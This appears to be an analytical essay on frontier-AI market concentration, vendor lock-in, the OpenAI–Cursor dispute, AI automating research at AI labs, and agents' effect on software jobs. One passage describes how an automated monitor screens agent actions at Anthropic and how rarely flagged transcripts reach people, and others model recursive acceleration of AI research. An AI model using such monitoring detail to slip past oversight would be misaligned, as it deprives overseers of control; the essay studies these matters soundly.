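GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. The economist DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead over other models has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The index has no natural zero, so the percentages mean little, but the leading models do score close together.

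A model lasts seven weeks at the top, but a company can last longer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but OpenAI often overtook itself, as when o1 replaced o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro each took the lead between December 2025 and April 2026. The lead was thin, though. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, compared with 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

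A few companies have the best models, but no single company dominates. A dominant provider could charge what it liked and decide who may use advanced AI. If OpenAI tried that, its customers could go to Anthropic or Google. Narayanan and Kapoor think the frontier will stay competitive unless a sudden leap, such as one from recursive improvement, puts one company far ahead, which they consider highly implausible. They wrote this before METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. If the other companies speed up too, the order needn't change, but the estimate is a reason to keep measuring the gap between them.

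### How concentrated is use?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. As a hypothetical example, suppose three providers have 40%, 30% and 20% of all use and ten others have 1% each. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 10 = 2,910, equivalent to a market of about 3.4 equal firms.

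Providers' shares depend on whose customers one counts. Michael Truell, who ran Cursor, said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of its traffic, but he had an interest in making that share sound small because OpenAI had just said it would leave Cursor. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to choose among many models, so its data probably make the market look less concentrated than it is. Contrary Research reports that businesses' use of models is concentrated among the top providers, with DeepSeek and smaller laboratories in single digits. But its parent company invests in start-ups and may gain from how investors see the market.

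If the three largest providers have a combined share of *S* per cent, they contribute at least *S*²/3 to the HHI, and exactly that if their shares are equal. This passes 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, when *S* reaches about 73. So if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together supply three quarters of the market, it is highly concentrated however they divide that share. It seems likely that they supply that much of the model access businesses pay for. Whether they supply three quarters of all AI use is much less certain, since companies also run open-weight models on their own machines, where outsiders can't count them.

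Market concentration can also differ depending on whether it is measured by spending or by tokens. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and SpaceXAI charged $6 for Grok 4.5, according to Quartz (2026). If these were the only two models and each produced half of all output, the HHI would be 5,000 by tokens but about 6,900 by spending. Spending is the better measure of market power, but token counts better indicate how far a flaw would spread.

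### Open weights as a way out

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, or 8 points on its index. Four months may slightly understate the lag, because Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Either lag is short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation to take. A hospital that needs five years to reorganise around AI loses little by using a model a few months behind the best, but a security team facing attackers with the newest models could lose much more.

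Most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's table come from China, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Chinese models give customers an alternative to the American providers, but a politically fragile one. According to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News, two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and recommended banning them from federal systems and contracts. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing such models out. The committees' report also concluded that the United States had no open model of its own with the price and performance the market required.

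A company can suddenly lose access to a closed model, but a developer can't switch off a model the company has already downloaded. The investor Tunguz describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks in June 2026, after an export order from the Department of Commerce required checks on foreign users. Competition between American providers offers limited protection against such interruptions, because the same government can give orders to all of them.

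### From interchangeable models to lock-in

If several companies sell nearly the same thing at similar cost and customers can switch freely, each gains by charging slightly less than the others. The price keeps falling until it reaches the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to produce it. Narayanan and Kapur think the market for model access comes unusually close to these conditions. With the invented numbers above, a provider would end up charging $1 for something that costs it $2 on average, so the fixed costs that keep newcomers out could also ruin existing providers.

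They cite the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies increased capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Investors may spend $4 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years with a 5% profit margin, providers would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue, and the higher figure is a quarter of current world economic output.

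Some prices have fallen as the theory predicts. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. By December, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, according to *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) on TecAdmin, a site for software administrators. The two models may differ in size, so the price for equal quality may have fallen by more or less than that.

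Narayanan and Kapur expect the providers to sell things that are harder to replace than a model. These include finished products such as Claude Code, systems that search a company's own records, and agents that providers market as "digital workers". Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first agent from a major provider designed to work like a colleague.

Suppose the contract agent from the first section has spent two years learning which suppliers deliver late and which clauses the lawyers always strike out. Another provider's model may be just as capable, but it would start without that knowledge. The company can switch easily only if it can take the agent's memory with it. Long contracts can also make switching harder, and employees may have learned to work with one provider's agent and forgotten how to do the job unaided.

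The essay forecasts lock-in rather than reporting that it has already happened. It acknowledges that large customers may insist on portability and that open standards could make the software around the models easy to replace. Providers have also tried and failed to build lock-in, as OpenAI did with its store for customised versions of ChatGPT. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already buy. This advantage could limit the newer companies' power or give Microsoft and Google that power instead.

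But the two authors probably understate how hard it already is to change models. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed kept an old model running because a newer one had broken their software, but they can do this only while the provider keeps the old model available. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 to stop working for developers on 11 December 2026, with six months' notice. Versions that customers had trained further would stop on the same day.

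A job that uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost 65 cents on GPT-5 mini. It costs $2 on GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends. It would cost only 20 cents on GPT-6 Luna, so a customer that tests the alternatives may well save money. However, OpenAI decides when customers have to do this testing, whereas an open-weight model would have kept working.

### The Cursor dispute

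Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several providers, most of which also sell their own coding tools. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules among the products SpaceX hoped to compete with when it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November.

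In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it was cancelling its contract with Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice it could, but said that Cursor would get no new models during the notice period.

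International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Truell saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Developers could have avoided part of the cutoff by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would have worked for chat and ordinary agent requests but not for autocomplete, automations or background agents, so the workaround was weakest for the tasks people delegate most fully.

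The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports, and at the end of the month SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models available and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections, but neither side disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would become a data-centre customer.

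In September the analyst firm IDC wrote in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon. The reversal makes that look overstated, since OpenAI apparently had something to lose too. Cursor was also in an unusually strong position, because it offered models from several other providers, had trained one of its own, and belonged to a company that rents out data centres. A small firm with one supplier would have had much less bargaining power, and its dispute would probably not have made the news.

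IDC also expected coding tools and models to become more closely integrated. The reversal doesn't contradict that, because a model developer now owns what had been a leading independent tool. Grok Build still offers other providers' models, but only as long as SpaceX and those providers allow it.

### What concentration does to the two accounts

Drexler's services model permits concentration, but concentration weakens its safety argument because services that look separate may run on the same model. The HHI divided by 10,000 gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It is the chance that two randomly chosen tokens came from the same provider's models, which is 29% with the invented shares above. A customer can do better than chance by choosing a checker from another provider. But there are only three providers at the frontier, so a customer who adds more checkers soon runs out of new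 providers, and models from different companies already share many errors.

Barnett thought two effects of concentration loosely cancelled out. A flaw in a foundation model could carry over to the many products derived from it, but a few large developers would be easier to control. Whether the effects do cancel out depends on someone finding the flaw. Regulators can inspect three companies much more easily than three thousand, and a correction to one model can reach every product built on it, but until then all those products have the flaw. OpenAI had weeks of warnings about its agents before the July attack, so having only one company to watch does not guarantee that anyone acts in time.

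Concentration among model providers is a problem for the normal-technology thesis's advice, but not for its forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability of society to absorb failures and recover from them. That is harder when many hospitals, banks and software companies would lose the same service on the same day. During an outage, competition among frontier providers helps only customers who have already arranged a substitute.

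Slow adoption may not help with this problem. In the normal-technology picture, the years that organisations spend adapting to AI give everyone time to correct mistakes. But during those years the contract agent also accumulates its memory and the staff forget how to work without it, so dependence on a provider can grow. Narayanan and Kapur therefore want rules on portability and switching costs before lock-in becomes entrenched. They note that American and British competition authorities are watching the industry but seem to have concentrated on its bottom layers, such as chips and models. Those authorities would learn more by measuring how long a company needs to move a working agent, with everything it has learned, to another provider.

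## How far have agents changed work inside and outside AI companies?

AI companies have given their agents the most work, and so depend on them the most. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

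In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how far AI has automated research and development tasks rather than counting code. The scale, designed by Epoch AI, runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. At level 3 AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at level 4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

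These are Anthropic's own figures, and its own models made the ratings. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. Even an accurate index would measure who does the work, not how fast research moves. If Claude takes over a task that wasn't delaying research, its share of the work rises but the next model arrives no sooner.

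"Supervises" can also mean that most of the watching is automatic, as it clearly is on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. About 30,000 agents were working there at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Researchers also look at the results they asked for, which these figures don't count.

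On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

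The median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. OpenAI can supply itself at cost, but most other employers would pay customer prices, so few would find it worthwhile to use agents this heavily.

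Some of the change is easier to see in people's habits. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding the office hours where it helped colleagues with their experiments. An Anthropic employee noted with some regret that each small favour Claude does is one a colleague no longer asks for.

### Does the research itself go faster?

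In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and judged that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. People also estimate these effects badly. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is better evidence of how well people judge AI's effect on their work than of how useful the tools are now.

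The fourfold estimate also conflicts with Narayanan's account of knowledge work, in which AI speeds up only the middle third and output can rise by at most half. AI has to remove half the time a job takes to double output, and three quarters to quadruple it. So either Anthropic's researchers greatly overestimate their gains, or AI can do much more than a third of their work.

The best outside evidence is METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of AI. If, for example, AI accounts for 60% of the increase, progress would have sped up to 1.4 times the old rate without it, for reasons such as more computing power.

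According to thezvi, the result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In May METR had criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

It is harder to tell whether the faster pace has lasted. In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated the speedup at a factor of at least 1.5. But thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate. The case for a sustained acceleration relies on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR could see them, but it says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

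A doubling of pace would not have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose that each new model makes research *a* times as fast, and that the next improvement requires *b* times as much research as the last one. If one model takes *T* months to develop, the next takes

*T* × *b*/*a*

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5 and a first model that takes 12 months, the next three take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5. The total never exceeds 48 months, however many models follow. In reality something would interrupt this pattern, but progress would still become extremely fast. If *a* is only 1.3, the next two models take about 14 and 16 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping.

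METR's estimate is mainly evidence about *a*. On *b*, thezvi reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic had METR's analysis of the bottlenecks redacted, so readers can't check the reasoning. Growth in computing could also hide a rise in *b* for a while, because a company can offset harder research by buying more chips.

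### Research with and without a score

AI already does some kinds of research better than people. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

That April, Anthropic also had agents research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the researchers, and their method did not transfer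 cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with no score to work toward. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

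The agents understood the questions and began in much the same directions as the people had. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI systems. These reviews pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions with OpenAI's own software.

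Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped lead the study, and its result favors their own thesis. But blind review has problems too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

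This result is compatible with METR's. *When AI builds itself* argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. If this is right, agents could double the pace of research even if they still couldn't write a decent paper. They would also let people test more of their own ideas.

Anthropic thinks judgment may be improving as well. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the person's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that the model usually has better judgment. The improvement between models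 is more informative, unless the judge favours answers that resemble its own.

### Automation piece by piece, with one model

Drexler expected AI research to speed up as AI took over one task after another, long before any agent could build its own successor. So far, AI research looks closer to what Drexler expected than to Bostrom's self-improving machine. Agents write code, watch training runs and repair infrastructure, while people decide what to try. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share.

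An episode in August suggests that the process doesn't depend on one particular system either. After OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model on security grounds, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase there made up about 85% of the loss. Research may have slowed more than this suggests, since computing use doesn't directly measure progress. But a project that consisted of one agent improving itself could not have moved to other models.

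The components are less separate than Drexler had in mind, since one general model does most of the jobs. Agents also increasingly pass hours of work to other agents. OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model after that model's initial training, saving researchers several weeks. This still involves a finished model working on a different one, which fits Drexler's separation between a system in use and the process that develops new ones. But the same arrangement could eventually build a successor without anyone directing it or any model modifying itself.

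His argument was reassuring partly because good research tools would arrive first and give people time to prepare. Anthropic's index rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months, which is a reason to doubt that this period will be long. The remaining tasks are probably harder, so the rise doesn't tell us when the index will reach 100%.

### Eight times the code, a third more software

Outside AI companies, programmers have adopted agents faster than any other large profession. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes his survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. One developer guessed that a job that used to take a week now took him two days.

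Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that agents have changed software engineers' work without making the engineers unnecessary. Their main statistical evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that deciding what to build and checking the result are still human bottlenecks.

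The numbers fit that explanation fairly well. Suppose that writing code takes a fraction *f* of the time needed for a release, and that agents make it eight times as fast. Releases then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/8)

This equals 1.3 when *f* is about 26%. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so 26% is plausible.

But releases vary in how much software they contain. If code rose eightfold and releases by 30%, the average release involved about six times as much new code. Some of that code may be padding or abandoned attempts. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from open-source developers who volunteered their data, only 44% of the code that agents produced remained in the version the developer saved. Some could also be improvements that users value, in which case counting releases would understate what agents contributed. Similarly,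 a developer who read the essay said his company's search engine works as well as it ever did, but colleagues complain that it has got worse because they now expect search to understand context.

The study also found that people did not use the resulting mobile apps any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that apps compete for a limited amount of attention, whereas businesses have almost endless uses for software. This matters to their prediction that demand for engineers may rise. Suppose that agents let each engineer produce *g* times as much, that the price of software falls in proportion, and that a 1% fall in price raises sales by *ε* per cent. The number of engineers needed then changes by a factor of about

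*g*^(*ε* − 1)

If *g* is 1.3, employers need 14% more engineers when *ε* is 1.5 and 12% fewer when *ε* is 0.5. The result for apps suggests a low *ε* in that part of the market. The essay cites history but no comparable measurement for business software.

The history of programming jobs is encouraging. DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, notes that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, whose job includes much more deciding and checking, so the profession as a whole had grown fivefold. That change took thirty years, however, and workers who can adapt over a career may not be able to do so in two years.

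### Layoffs, hiring and young workers

Several companies have said AI allowed them to cut jobs. Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, and its founder credited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had already adopted.

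New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed reports and none said yes. By late May 2026, one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 jobs out of about 25,000. Companies may have reasons not to report automation as a cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

This is good evidence against the executives' stories but weak evidence that AI isn't displacing anyone. The two authors say AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, because firing people is expensive and means losing their knowledge. If so, there would be few layoffs whether AI's effect on jobs was large or small.

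A more relevant study, by Federal Reserve economists, found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would be without AI. Over three years, that comes to 8% or 9% fewer jobs. The study could not count self-employed people, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own businesses. Even so, the effect is large for a technology that is said to have barely begun to affect the economy.

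The effect on people looking for their first job could be much larger. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, 10 leave every year, and it normally hires 15, so it grows by 5%. If AI reduces its growth to 2%, it hires 12, a fifth fewer, without laying anyone off.

A reader who commented on the essay said that demand for junior engineers was already falling dramatically. Beginners learn by doing the execution work that agents now do, so in five years there might not be enough experienced people to decide and deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individual careers to be rocky, but this objection also challenges their model, which depends on a steady supply of people with judgment. The change the model describes may reduce that supply.

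It is hard to tell how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Comparing young workers in occupations exposed to AI with young workers in other occupations doesn't fully separate these causes, because the exposed occupations include many of the technology jobs added during the boom. Comparing young workers with older colleagues at the same company is better, but companies often cut junior hiring first in a downturn.

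### What counts as diffusion?

People who disagree about the speed of diffusion often mean different things by it. Suppose that 95 of a law firm's 100 lawyers have access to a chatbot, 40 use it every week, and 2 have jobs that the firm has redesigned around it. The firm's adoption rate is 95%, 40% or 2%, depending on whether adoption means access, weekly use or a redesigned job.

Official statistics have this problem too. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether they use it in any business function. A bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. A rise between the two versions therefore doesn't show that AI use grew, and neither version measures how much the business has changed.

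Access and regular use have both spread unevenly. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much. Use was higher in richer countries, as it was with earlier technologies. In January 2026, Anthropic found that use was still concentrated in a few kinds of task, mostly coding. These data cover only one company's product, which programmers particularly like, but they don't suggest that every profession was changing at once.

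Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. This division of labour is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it doesn't show whether people will keep making the plans once they trust the agents more.

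The normal-technology thesis is mainly about the reorganisation of work. In his July keynote, published on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that this reorganisation had not really started even in software engineering. He speculated that companies might one day have agents write software for each team and no longer need software companies as we know them. By that standard he is right, since most programmers still build the same kinds of product for the same kinds of employer.

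The standard may be too strict, though. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change before anyone can merge it, and the company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Engineers there now direct and review work they used to do themselves. A factory owner who had changed every worker's job and replaced the inspectors would have begun to reorganise, even if the building kept its old layout.

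Narayanan and Kapoor described the slow final stage in April 2025, before most of these agents existed, so they can't fairly be accused of inventing a strict definition to escape bad news. But a forecast about this stage can be checked only if somebody measures it, and the usual surveys don't. It would help to count the companies that have abolished or created job categories because of agents, or have stopped having people check particular kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lack of data on poorly supervised use one of the most serious gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists the data needed to track AI's impact among the things struggling to keep up.

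### Is software ahead of other work, or different from it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI hasn't caused mass layoffs among software engineers, whose work has few regulatory barriers, most other professions are probably even safer. This is reasonable as far as regulation goes, but they also say that people stay in charge of delivery partly because today's AI is too unreliable to be trusted with important code. If reliability improves, this protection will weaken in every profession. They answer that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, but they are recommending that choice rather than predicting it.

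Slow change elsewhere doesn't yet favour either side. The normal-technology thesis predicts it, but the *AI 2027* scenario also has AI companies speeding up their own research before most of the economy changes. The software industry provides somewhat better support for the thesis, because employment there is still growing, contrary to the expectation that agents would replace programmers as soon as they could write good code. A doubling in the pace of research at the laboratories within about a year is evidence against it, because a gradual account would predict a smaller increase.

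So the contrast with software doesn't yet show which picture is right for most of the economy. Regulators mostly leave software alone, and a computer can check much of the result. Comparing occupations that have only one of these features would help show which matters more. Preparing tax returns is heavily regulated but fairly easy to check, while market research is lightly regulated but hard to check. If agents transform tax preparation first, the main obstacle was what AI could do reliably, and better models could remove it quickly in other fields. If market research changes first, rules and liability were holding other fields back, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, and better models alone won't speed up change much.
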